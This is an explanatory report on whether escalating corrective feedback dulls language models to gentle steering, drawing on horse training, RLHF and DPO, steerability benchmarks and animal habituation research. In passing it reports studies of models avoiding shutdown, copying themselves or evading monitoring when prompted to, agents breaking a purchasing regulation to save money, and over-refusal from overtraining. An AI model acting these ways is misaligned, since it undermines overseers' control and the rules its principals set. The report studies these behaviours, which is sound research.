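# Whether escalating corrective feedback makes language models less responsive to gentle steering

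## The question and how language models are corrected

Riders say that a horse has a "hard mouth" when it no longer answers a light pull on the rein, and "lazy sides" when it ignores the rider's leg. In the fourth century BC, Xenophon told grooms in *On the Art of Horsemanship* never to lead a horse by the rein, because this hardens the mouth on one side, and warned that a bit sitting too high makes the mouth lose feeling. McLean and Christensen (2017), in *The application of learning theory in horse training*, trace both faults to riders who use more pressure than they intend and keep it on even after the horse responds correctly. The horse then habituates, meaning that its response to a repeated stimulus weakens for reasons other than tired muscles or dulled senses. Fenner, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of pre-conditioning on behavior and physiology of horses*, write that riders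 then tend to use more rein pressure and a harsher bit.

Horses can respond to very slight cues. McLean and Christensen describe Clever Hans, a horse that people over a century ago believed could count. Hans had learned to read slight postures that the people around him did not know they were making.

People also correct language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers do it in training, and users do it in conversation. The question is whether heavy or escalating correction makes a model less responsive, somewhat as a relentless rein does to a horse. If so, the model might afterwards need a forceful instruction, one with capitals, absolute words, threats or repetition, where gentle steering, a mild or brief hint, used to be enough. Much of the answer depends on how models are corrected.

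### What developers do when they correct a model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it, and repeats. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, at first by having the model predict trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a very good autocomplete. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on later-stage training, shows a model at this stage completing "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continuing with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops.

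Much of that work is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for this step in building InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. This is correction only in a limited sense, because the data contain answers to imitate but no mistakes to penalize.

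In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the standard set-up, one prompt and one answer make a complete episode, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

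Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The more wrongly the model ranks a pair, the more that pair changes the weights, so a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes them. In practice, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

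Both methods also keep the model close to its starting point. RLHF subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO builds the same restraint into its comparison of answers. The restraint is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because an unrestrained model can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. Developers choose the strength of the restraint, which together with the number of training steps gives a fairly concrete meaning to corrective pressure, or how strongly training pushes a model toward a target behaviour. Too much pressure causes well-known problems. Lambert lists wordiness, flattery and over-refusal, such as a model refusing to explain how to "kill" (stop) a process on a Linux computer.

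Training recipes have grown much larger since InstructGPT. By Lambert's figures, InstructGPT was trained on roughly 10,000 instruction examples in 2022, while Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, plus about a million preference pairs. By 2026, leading models went through many rounds of training. Some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. If the amount of correction alone made models less responsive, the newest ones should be the hardest to steer with a mild request, but this would be difficult to test by comparing older and newer models, because their size and the kind of data also changed over those years.

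### Weights and context

When a user scolds a chatbot, the model's weights don't change. The rebuke is added to the context, which is the text the model processes before it writes its next answer. Models can learn a good deal from context, but MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that this learning disappears before the next conversation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A chatbot that recalls a user's name or looks something up in a file is still frozen, because memory and retrieval only add text to the context.

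A horse carries what a heavy-handed rider teaches it to the next rider, but angry users don't change a frozen model's weights. Scolding could still make a model less responsive to gentle correction within one conversation, while the angry text remains in the context, or for one user if a memory feature carries that text into later conversations. It could affect all users only if the developer collected the exchanges and trained the model on them.

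That can now happen quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into reward signals and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the model's edits survived in the users' code 2.28% more often. Users' irritation therefore affects the model's weights, and training on it seems to have made the model more useful, but the team did not measure how mild a request Composer would act on.

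The same team reports that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Without a fix, its rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Riders may find this a little like a horse that has stopped offering anything, but the cause was a quirk in the scoring, which the team corrected.

### Earlier comparisons with horses

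Other writers have already compared AI to horses. In *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) use riding as a metaphor for partnership and describe "taming and habituation" in both horses and AI. By habituation they mean fitting a powerful helper into human surroundings and workflows, which is close to the opposite of what riders worry about when a horse stops responding. They offer the metaphor as a guide to design and report no experiments.

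Machine Ethology's *The Round Pen* (2026), an essay by a rider, is closer to this report's question. Its author writes that RLHF at its worst produces "learned helplessness with a loss function". Learned helplessness is the state of an animal that has stopped trying to escape something unpleasant after finding no way out. A loss function is the quantity that training is designed to reduce. The author acknowledges that the comparison between horses and language models is limited, because horses are sentient prey animals that perceive the world through their bodies.

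The concern in the essay, though, is "fluent compliance", in which a model gives way too easily, whereas a hard-mouthed horse does not give way enough. Two people who know horses can thus draw opposite predictions about models from the same comparison. That is a fair reason to treat the comparison as a source of hypotheses and to look for evidence elsewhere.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for expecting hard-mouthed models runs as follows.

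1. Pressure that a trainer does not release for the right response dulls animals to light cues.
2. Correcting a model resembles such pressure in the respects that matter.
3. Heavier correction therefore raises the strength of instruction that a model needs.
4. Escalation makes this worse.

The "therefore" rests on an analogy with horses, but the claim it introduces is about models, and researchers can test it on models directly. A clear result would make the analogy unnecessary.

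The claim about horses would be weaker if unreleased pressure mostly made them jumpier, and sometimes it does. McLean and Christensen describe sensitisation, a strengthening of response after arousing or painful stimuli, as the opposite of habituation. *Teaching Direction Control in Horse Riding*, a study of riding instruction, lists anxiety and resistance as results of excessive or inconsistent pressure. The claim would also be weaker if feeble pressure dulled horses as much as strong pressure. In *Equine Responses to Acceleration and Deceleration Cues*, McKenzie, Fenner and colleagues (2020) note that a horse can learn to ignore cues too weak to motivate it. Their survey of 1,819 horses only partly supported their prediction that horses with more riders, whose signals are presumably less consistent, would respond less. These horses were harder to speed up but easier to slow down. The effects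 were small, and owners may simply choose horses of that sort for sharing.

The comparison of correction to physical pressure looks like the weakest part of the argument. A rider cues and corrects with the same rein, and a heavy pull is a stronger version of a light one, so a horse that has learned to ignore heavy pulls might well ignore light ones too. In training, the model never receives the correction as a stimulus. An algorithm changes the weights after the answer is complete, and the gentle instruction comes later, as text. In conversation, the scolding and the hint share a channel, since both are text, but the weights do not change. Neither ordinary training nor ordinary use therefore combines a shared channel with a lasting effect, as riding does.

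Timing is another difficulty. Release means ending the pressure when the right response comes, but an episode of one prompt and one answer has no obvious point at which to do this. The closest equivalent is perhaps in DPO, where the push fades as the model comes to rank a pair correctly. This is more like a rider who eases the reins than one who keeps pulling. Evidence that correction generally fades in this way, or that it depends on what the user asked for, would count against the comparison. Training that rewards the same behaviour whatever the user asks would support it, as might the multi-turn training that Lambert places in 2026, if the pressure there persists across an exchange.

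Early evidence suggests that heavier correction reduces how strongly a model needs to be instructed. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could answer questions about computer code but required "more careful prompting". InstructGPT, which they made by fine-tuning GPT-3, could do so from plain instructions, even though such tasks were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

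But this compares some correction with none, so it leaves open the possibility that early correction makes a model more responsive and later correction makes it less so. Refuting the premise would require a series of models that differ only in how heavily they were corrected, with mild wording working as well on the most heavily corrected as on the least. *Learning, Fast and Slow* offers weak support for the premise. It describes a method that stores task-specific lessons in the context, which lets the weights stay closer to the original model. Models that learned this way adapted better to a second task than models that learned through their weights alone. The support is weak because adapting to a new task under further training is different from heeding a mild request.

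Escalation can mean increasing pressure within one attempt until the response comes, or increasing it from one attempt to the next. Horse trainers deliberately do the first. In an experiment by Fenner and colleagues with 68 horses, handlers increased the tension on one rein until the horse stepped back, then let go. Over eight trials, the total tension needed to back a horse five metres fell, but the average tension did not change significantly. The results are therefore clearer evidence that the horses became quicker than that they learned to respond to lighter pressure. The International Society for Equitation Science's *10 training principles* recommend giving a light signal before applying pressure, so that the horse learns to respond to the signal alone. Xenophon advised riders to pull firmly enough for the horse to notice and to yield as soon as it responds.

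If all this is right, escalation that ends in release teaches a response to light cues, and the premise could hold only for escalation without release or for escalation from one attempt to the next. The premise would be false for models if escalating correction left them no harder to steer than steady correction of the same total amount. A test would have to specify who is escalating, because a result about users may not apply to developers, or the reverse. A user who repeats a request in capitals adds text to one conversation, while a developer who runs another, harsher round of training changes the model's weights for everyone.

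## What it means to respond to a gentle instruction, and how to measure it

To test whether correction makes a model less responsive, researchers first need a definition of responsiveness that they can measure on the same model before and after correction. A rider can use a gauge on the rein to record how hard a pull it takes to make a horse step back, but there is no equivalent gauge for text.

Suppose a user wants short answers from a chatbot. A gentle request might be "shorter is fine", a plain one "please keep it short", and a forceful one "KEEP IT SHORT. NEVER write more than two sentences!" A researcher can add each wording to the same set of questions, run each combination many times, and record the share of answers that are short. Plotting that share against the strength of the wording gives a response curve.

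### The response curve

A simple formula for such a curve is

P = σ(a + b·s)

where P is the chance that the model follows and s is the strength of the cue. The bias, a, is how far the model leans towards the behaviour when there is no cue at all. The gain, b, is how much each extra unit of cue strength adds.

The sum a + b·s is in log-odds. Odds are the chance of following the instruction divided by the chance of not following it, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.1. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero, and anything less likely has negative log-odds. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability. Its curve is S-shaped, nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steepest in the middle. The response threshold is the weakest cue that works half the time. At that point a + b·s is zero,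 so s = −a/b.

The table compares three imaginary models, with a gentle cue set at s = 1, a plain one at s = 2 and a forceful one at s = 4.

| Model | a | b | Threshold | No cue | Gentle | Plain | Forceful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 27% | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Raised threshold | −4 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2% | 8% | 27% | 88% |
| Lower gain | −1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 73% |

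The model with the raised threshold is the closest to a hard-mouthed horse. It has nearly stopped following gentle requests, but a tester who used only forceful ones would see a fall from 99% to 88%, and might miss even that with a few dozen trials. The loss is 3 log-odds units at every strength of instruction, which divides the odds of following by about 20. The baseline model's odds of following a forceful instruction are about 148 to 1, high enough that it would still follow most of the time after that loss, but its odds of following a gentle one are less than 2 to 1 to begin with.

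Lower gain is easier to detect with forceful instructions, because making an instruction more forceful no longer increases compliance much. In this example, lower gain also raises the threshold, which depends on both a and b. But gain can fall without changing the threshold. With a = −0.33 and b = 0.5, the threshold stays at 0.67, and the model follows 54% of gentle requests but only 84% of forceful ones. Telling these cases apart requires measuring compliance at several cue strengths.

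Measuring responsiveness also requires a condition with no cue, which shows the default behaviour. Without a cue, the model with the raised threshold gives short answers 2% of the time, against 27% for the baseline, so it could equally have a strong habit of writing at length. This test can't distinguish that habit from a general insensitivity to instructions. Asking for long answers would, because a generally insensitive model would also need a stronger request for those, while a model with a habit of writing at length would need hardly any prompting.

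The weak point of the formula is s, because nobody knows whether a forceful instruction is twice as strong as a plain one. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 are a choice. Researchers who know only the order of the cues can report the threshold as a wording ("works from 'please' upwards") and compare two versions of a model on the same list of cues, but they can't compare gains across different lists. The formula also assumes that a stronger cue always works at least as well as a weaker one, which isn't always true of real models.

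### A curve from real models

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, came close to drawing such curves. They had twelve models act as purchasing assistants in a simulated company, told them to watch costs, and asked them to choose among five suppliers of toner cartridges. A state regulation in the assistants' standing instructions called for suppliers with an environmental certificate, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. In one experiment, they varied the verb in the regulation. The table shows, for each of five models, the share of choices that complied when the instructions mentioned no fine.

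| Model | "Requires", "mandates", "must use" | "Should use", "expects" | "Recommends", "encourages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 94% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 68% | 54% | 40% |

Ten of the twelve models complied every time under the strongest verbs, so a test using only those verbs could not have distinguished them. Under the weakest verbs, compliance ranged from 4% to 100%. Grok's compliance fell sharply between "expects" and "recommends", while GLM's declined gradually and was never very high.

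Grok can respond to mild wording. It complied 60% of the time when the instructions said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, with no verb of obligation. This vaguer cue worked far better than "recommends", probably because a recommendation implies that the rule is optional, and an assistant told to save money may then reasonably buy the cheaper toner. The verbs changed the meaning of the regulation as well as the force of the wording. A cleaner test would keep the obligation fixed and vary only the tone.

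### What the common tests measure

The best-known tests of instruction following mostly use explicit constraints. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places IFEval, FollowBench, InFoBench and IFBench in this tradition. A typical item sets a length, a keyword or a format, often using one fixed template per constraint. Such items are popular because a short program can check the answer, which also makes them convenient for training. But a request like "answer using exactly eight words" is explicit, so a high score shows that a model can follow clear orders and gives little information about how strong a hint must be before the model responds to it.

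Some studies of steerability, a model's ability to change its behaviour as instructed in the prompt, have a similar gap. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios that could lead an AI system to avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short passage either encouraging such behaviour or forbidding it. The instruction-trained 30-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 82% of cases with encouragement and 3% with the prohibition, a difference of 79 percentage points. Before instruction training, the difference was 35 points. Instruction training therefore seems to have made the model much more responsive to explicit text, which is some evidence against the idea that correction makes models less responsive in general. However, both passages were explicit, so the experiment did not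 test the gentler instructions between these extremes, where a raised threshold would show.

Milder wording does not fully solve the problem, because many requests are so easy that models follow them however they are phrased. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving models two contradictory but harmless instructions at once, such as to argue that remote work helps productivity and to argue that it hurts. With nothing to favour either instruction, the five models tested usually tried to follow both. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction, such as a claim of urgency or authority, and measured how far the answers shifted towards that instruction. The rival instruction moves the model from the flat top of the curve to the steep part, where a small difference in the cue makes a visible difference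 in the result. A researcher could use the same method with hints of varying mildness.

### Not noticing and not complying

When a model fails to follow a mild request, the request may have had no effect on its processing, or it may have had an effect that something else outweighed. Both cases appear as the same failure on the response curve. The difference matters to a rider, because a horse that feels the rein and resists needs different handling from one that no longer feels it.

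One sign that a model has noticed a cue is that it mentions it. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 answers in which a model chose a supplier that broke the rule, and 96% of them referred to the regulation or its enforcement. Often the model named the rule and then argued that the savings justified breaking it, so making models better at noticing the rule would not have prevented many of these failures.

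The remaining 4% are harder to interpret, because a model can use information without mentioning it. Researchers can check for this by asking the model separately which answer the instruction favours. They can also look for partial effects. If a request for brevity shortens an answer from 200 words to 185, but the tester set the limit at 150, the pass rate is zero even though the request clearly had an effect.

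A model can also respond too much. If someone asks for a slightly more formal email and the model writes a legal notice, a test that checks only whether the text became more formal would record a success. Detecting this overreaction requires measuring how much the model changed the text.

### Requests that come in degrees

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) built such a measure for rewriting text. They scored passages from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas instead of a model's judgement. Every request named three of these qualities to change. The prompt used "slightly" for a change of less than 0.2, "much" for more than 0.5, and neither word for changes in between. The main test paired each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests.

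The researchers treat the original text, the goal and the rewrite as points in a space with one dimension for each quality of the text. The steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the goal, and it has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the line from the original to the goal, as a fraction of the change requested. Side effects are movement away from that line, as a fraction of the movement the model made. If someone asks for a harder text and gets one that is harder but also more formal, the added formality is a side effect.

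Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were barely smaller. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion version. The median side-effect score was 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of its family on this measure, where 1 would mean that none of the change was in the requested direction. Much of the trouble came from separating qualities that usually go together in writing. Llama 3.3 70B made larger errors when a request moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions (0.54) than in the same direction (0.40).

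Miscalibration is a flawed measure of unresponsiveness, though, because it doesn't distinguish undershooting from overshooting. A model that returns the text unchanged scores 1, and so does a model that makes exactly twice the requested change. It would be better to report the two kinds of error separately when testing for unresponsiveness.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on this task, giving higher rewards for smaller errors. They simplified the task so that each request called for a change in either difficulty or formality. Average miscalibration fell from 0.99, about what a model would score by doing nothing, to 0.29. The model copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases before training and in none afterwards. This correction made the model more responsive to graded requests, presumably because the reward depended on the specific change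 requested. Average side effects did not improve (0.15 before and 0.16 after).

The researchers also report that training helped the model control difficulty and formality independently. They cite the difference in side effects between requests that moved the two together and requests that moved them apart, which shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But it shrank mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on the easier requests, which moved the two together. Side effects on the harder, opposed requests hardly changed (0.330 to 0.317).

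*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to set the share of time that a team of architects spends on innovation, after an instruction to spend, for example, "slightly more" or "drastically more" time on it. With sampling randomness set to zero, the ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly".

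The prompt in that version did not mention the current share, so the right answer to "slightly more" is unclear. When Tabach added the current share, it affected the answers more than the choice of word did. From a starting point of 0% or 5%, strong words produced answers about 40 points higher than weak ones. From 75%, all ten words produced 80%. From 89%, the weak words still produced small increases, while "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of the 30 runs for each word. This contradicts the formula's assumption that stronger cues work better, though the behaviour is understandable because 89% left little room for a substantial increase.

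Tabach tested one model and did not compare it with people, who may not distinguish "somewhat" from "mildly" either. Tabach also did not test the instruction without a degree word, so one can't tell whether the model treated "slightly" as a small amount or ignored the word and gave its usual answer to any request for more.

### Wording that should not matter

Models also respond to parts of the prompt that carry no instruction, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each task the same and varied only the layout, such as capital letters, spacing and whether a colon or a dash followed "Answer". On one task, this changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by 76 points. The median spread across 53 tasks and several models was 7.5 points, even with only ten layouts sampled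 per task. Larger models and instruction-trained ones were still sensitive to layout.

Some of the sensitivity in such studies came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve versions of each prompt. Common scoring methods look for an answer in a set form, or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, as Sclar and colleagues mostly did. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under these methods ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model judged whether each answer was right in substance, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of 140,000 answers from four models, also found that differences in accuracy between layouts depended heavily on whether a program could extract the answer.

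Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the twelve prompts changed whether the answer was right. These changes largely cancel out in an average, but they can still affect a user who asks a single question.

More recent measurements suggest that models have become less sensitive to rephrasing but are still sensitive to messy text. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type of change. For typos, split words and similar damage, the drop averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. For paraphrases, it was 0.4 points for Claude and at most 1.2 for the six open models, but 5.7 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. A model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions, so human rewordings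 could lower accuracy more.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are steadier. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B lost about twice as much on average as the 70B version, but *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that larger models within a family were less stable when questions were reworded.

Even in newer models, compliance with precise instructions depends on the wording. Zhan and colleagues asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of an exact length. The models complied with "Answer using exactly N words" 49% of the time and with "Use no word count except N" 19% of the time. Five people all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" meant the same as the plain version, yet it lowered compliance by 12 points. Lenient marking can't explain much of this, since the test only counts words. Negative wording doesn't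 fully explain it either. In a related test with nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance by 18 points, and when the task was to produce output in JSON, a strict data format, an instruction with "avoid" did better than the positive one. None of these sentences is gentler than another, so a study of gentle steering that used only one phrase for each level of force could easily mistake an awkward sentence for a weak cue. Such a study would need several phrasings at each level.

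Developers can reduce this sensitivity through training. For *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) trained models on several phrasings of each task. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions. Two methods for resolving these conflicts nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

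Lower prompt sensitivity is a gain in robustness for trivia questions, but a model that ignored its prompt altogether would also have no prompt sensitivity. If developers trained a model to give the same answer to "explain this" and "explain this, briefly if you can", its sensitivity score would improve even though it had lost the ability to respond to a gentle request. Accuracy would not reveal the loss, because the long and brief answers could both be correct. Even urgency may carry information. Geng and colleagues found that it can decide which of two instructions a model follows, and they note that people respond to it too. A fall in prompt sensitivity after heavy correction would therefore be ambiguous. To interpret it, researchers would have to check whether the model still changes its answer when a small change in wording changes the request.

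### A hard case: "maybe keep it a little shorter"

Suppose a user asks how vaccines work and adds "maybe keep it a little shorter". Length varies from one run to the next, so to score the result, a researcher first needs several answers to the same question without the added phrase. Say these average 200 words. The researcher then needs to set a range that counts as a little shorter, ideally by asking people. Suppose that range is 150 to 190 words.

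Suppose a model normally answers a prompt in 200 words, and the user adds "maybe make it a bit shorter." An answer of 170 words follows the request. An answer of 60 words overshoots, though it would pass a test that checked only whether the answer was shorter. If the same model wrote 230 words when the request said "perhaps" instead of "maybe," the difference would come from wording that should not matter. An answer of 200 words could mean that the request had no effect or that something outweighed it, and "maybe" makes this harder to judge because it leaves the choice open. A model that kept the full length and explained that the safety advice needed the room would have noticed the request and arguably respected it. It seems best to count such answers separately.

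The example also shows that an instruction can be stronger in two ways. It can call for a bigger change ("Make it much shorter") or for the same small change with more force ("you MUST make it a little shorter!"). Tabach and Chang and colleagues varied the size of the change, and Okamoto and colleagues came closer to varying the force. For the comparison with horses, s should be force, with the size of the change held fixed.

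## What repeated and rising stimuli do to animals' responses

If pulling harder and harder gives a horse a hard mouth, then strong stimuli must weaken its response to light ones. For about a century, psychologists have exposed animals, often rats, to repeated noises, puffs of air and electric shocks. Most of their experiments tested whether the animal gets used to the strong stimulus itself, which is slightly different from riders' complaint that the horse responds less to light pulls.

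### Habituation and what resembles it

*Some Effects of Prior Experience with Shock on Emotional Conditioning* (Brimer, 1961) describes a case from the 1930s in which the psychologist Humphrey put a snail on a wooden board and jerked the board every two seconds. At first the snail drew in its antennae at each jerk, but it soon stopped responding.

A weaker response to a repeated stimulus counts as habituation only if it was not caused by tired muscles or by sensory adaptation, a temporary dulling of the sense organs. *Habituation to pain* quotes these exclusions from a widely used 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues.

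Sensory adaptation usually passes quickly. Brimer mentions a loss of sensitivity to salt that had mostly worn off after 30 seconds, whereas spiders that had stopped reacting to a tuning fork went on ignoring it for days. Presenting a new stimulus is a quicker test than waiting to see how long the lost response takes to return. If a snail that has stopped reacting to one stimulus draws in its antennae as soon as someone touches it, its muscles are not tired.

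Extinction is the weakening of a learned response that is no longer reinforced, as when a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. Brimer reserves "habituation" for unlearned responses such as flinching, though he notes that Pavlov saw extinction and habituation as much alike. By Brimer's distinction, a horse that stops responding to light pressure from the rider's leg because responding no longer ends the pressure shows something closer to extinction. Rewards can also lose their effect even when they continue. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* treats this as habituation and predicts that an animal will respond less and less within a session as the same reward is repeated.

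Learned helplessness depends on whether the animal has any control, so researchers test for it by comparing animals that can end a shock with animals that receive the same shocks but can't end them. Stanley and Monkman, whose work Brimer reviews, made this comparison in eight-day-old mice and tested them again at about 90 days on a task in which they could avoid shock. Mice that had been able to end the early shocks had a median response time of 1.6 seconds. The median was 1.8 seconds both for mice that had not been able to end them and for mice that had received no early shocks, so having no control did no visible harm.

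Dinsmoor and Campbell found that after 15 minutes of inescapable shock, rats took longer to first press a bar that would turn off a later shock. Dinsmoor proposed that the rats had learned to pull their paws off the grid at each pulse, which interfered with pressing the bar. Neither this explanation nor learned helplessness requires the rats to have become less sensitive to shock.

Sensitisation, the strengthening of a response, can occur in the same series of stimuli as habituation. When MacDonald gave people 50 electric shocks, most said the ones "toward the middle" were the most unpleasant. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) summarises Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory, which explains how a response can rise and then fall. In this theory, one group of nerve cells responds less with each repetition while another raises arousal, and the animal's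 response depends on their combined activity.

### How far habituation spreads

A horse habituated to heavy pulls will ignore light ones only if the habituation carries over between pulls of different strengths, and carry-over is usually partial. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) lists ten characteristics on which researchers broadly agree. One is stimulus specificity, meaning that an animal habituated to one stimulus still responds to a sufficiently different one.

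People who have habituated to a sound can respond more strongly when it is played more quietly. When experimenters habituated people to tones of 95 decibels (dB) and then played a tone of 65 dB, which has a thousandth of the power, the people responded more. The result fits Sokolov's theory that the nervous system keeps a model of recent stimuli and responds to whatever fails to match it. But the listeners may just have noticed a change, so this is weaker evidence about cues that an animal has learned to obey.

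Another of the ten characteristics is dishabituation, in which the response to the original stimulus increases again after a different stimulus interrupts the series. The dual-process theory attributes this to sensitisation, a sudden rise in arousal. But Steiner and Barry, in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, report that their earlier experiments on sweating responses found that dishabituation was independent of sensitisation, at least for stimuli that meant nothing to the participants. Either way, an animal whose response returns after an interruption has not lost the ability to respond. If a horse's hard mouth were caused purely by habituation, the horse should respond more to the bit, at least briefly, after a surprise.

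Animals habituate faster or more completely to weak stimuli than to strong ones, and may not habituate noticeably to very intense stimuli at all. This fits poorly with the idea that heavy-handed treatment dulls an animal's responses. In an experiment by Taylor that Brimer describes, three groups of 20 received 50 puffs of air to the eye, and blinking declined relatively more in response to the milder puffs. An animal should therefore habituate more readily to constant gentle signals than to constant forceful ones.

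That leaves open how strong stimuli affect the response to a mild, repeated one. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated something close to this with a model devised by the psychologist Allan Wagner. The model treats an animal's representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements. A stimulus activates a share of the resting elements, and a stronger stimulus activates a larger share. Active elements then become spent, and the stimulus can't activate them again until they slowly return to rest. In one example, a stimulus at first activates 80% of the elements. When it is repeated 32 time steps later, about half are still spent, so activation peaks only about half as high.

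This effect wears off between sessions, but the model also forms a lasting association between the stimulus and the surroundings. This association moves elements into the spent state before the stimulus arrives, and strong stimuli build it up faster. After four strong presentations, the simulated animal responded less to a medium stimulus in the next session than after four weak ones.

This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that strong stimuli dull an animal to weaker ones, but it is a simulation, and it works only if habituation depends on the surroundings, which is true only in some cases. Dissegna and colleagues cite Siegel's finding that rats that had become tolerant to morphine in one place lost much of their tolerance when they received the drug somewhere new. They also cite an experiment by Jordan, Strasser and McHale that measured several responses in the same rats.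 Habituation depended on the surroundings when the researchers measured how much a stimulus interrupted licking or bar pressing, but not when they measured how much a loud noise startled the rats. The model's basis for predicting carry-over may therefore not apply to startle, the response measured in the best-known experiment on rising intensity.

### Raising the intensity step by step

Davis and Wagner (1969) measured how strongly rats startled at a 120 dB tone after hearing different series of tones. Rats that had heard tones get louder in steps startled less than rats that had heard constant loud tones. They also startled less than rats that had heard the same tones in random order, so the order must have mattered.

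Ponce, Quintana and colleagues (2011), in *Habituation of the eyeblink response in humans*, found the same pattern in people. They played 110 short tones to each of two groups. One group heard every tone at 90 dB. The other started at 60 dB and went up in steps of 3 dB, which works out to ten tones per level. On the last ten tones, which both groups heard at 90 dB, the rising group blinked less, although the constant group had already heard a hundred tones at that level. A plausible explanation is that people habituate easily to the quiet tones, and each level is close enough to the one before for the habituation to carry over. Ponce and colleagues add that experiments on autonomic responses in people, such as sweating, have not consistently shown the advantage of rising intensity.

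Miller (1960) trained rats to withstand punishment by using a rising series of shocks. By Brimer's account, the rats ran down an alley to food and received gradually stronger shocks in the goal box. When Miller then gave them an intense shock there, they ran faster, and more often reached the food within three minutes, than rats with no previous shocks. Terris and Barnes later found that rats resist intense shock if it is introduced gradually. Solomon (1964) reviewed such experiments in *Punishment* and concluded that punishment tends to be less effective if its intensity rises slowly than if it starts at full strength.

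Miller's comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradual rise, because the other rats had no earlier shocks. Constant shock can have a similar effect. Steckle and O'Kelly raised 17 young rats for 32 days in cages where they had to stand on an electrified grid to drink. The rats later had to cross a grid with a slightly stronger shock to reach water. After the researchers stopped providing the water, these rats still made 20 crossings on average, against 7 for the comparison groups.

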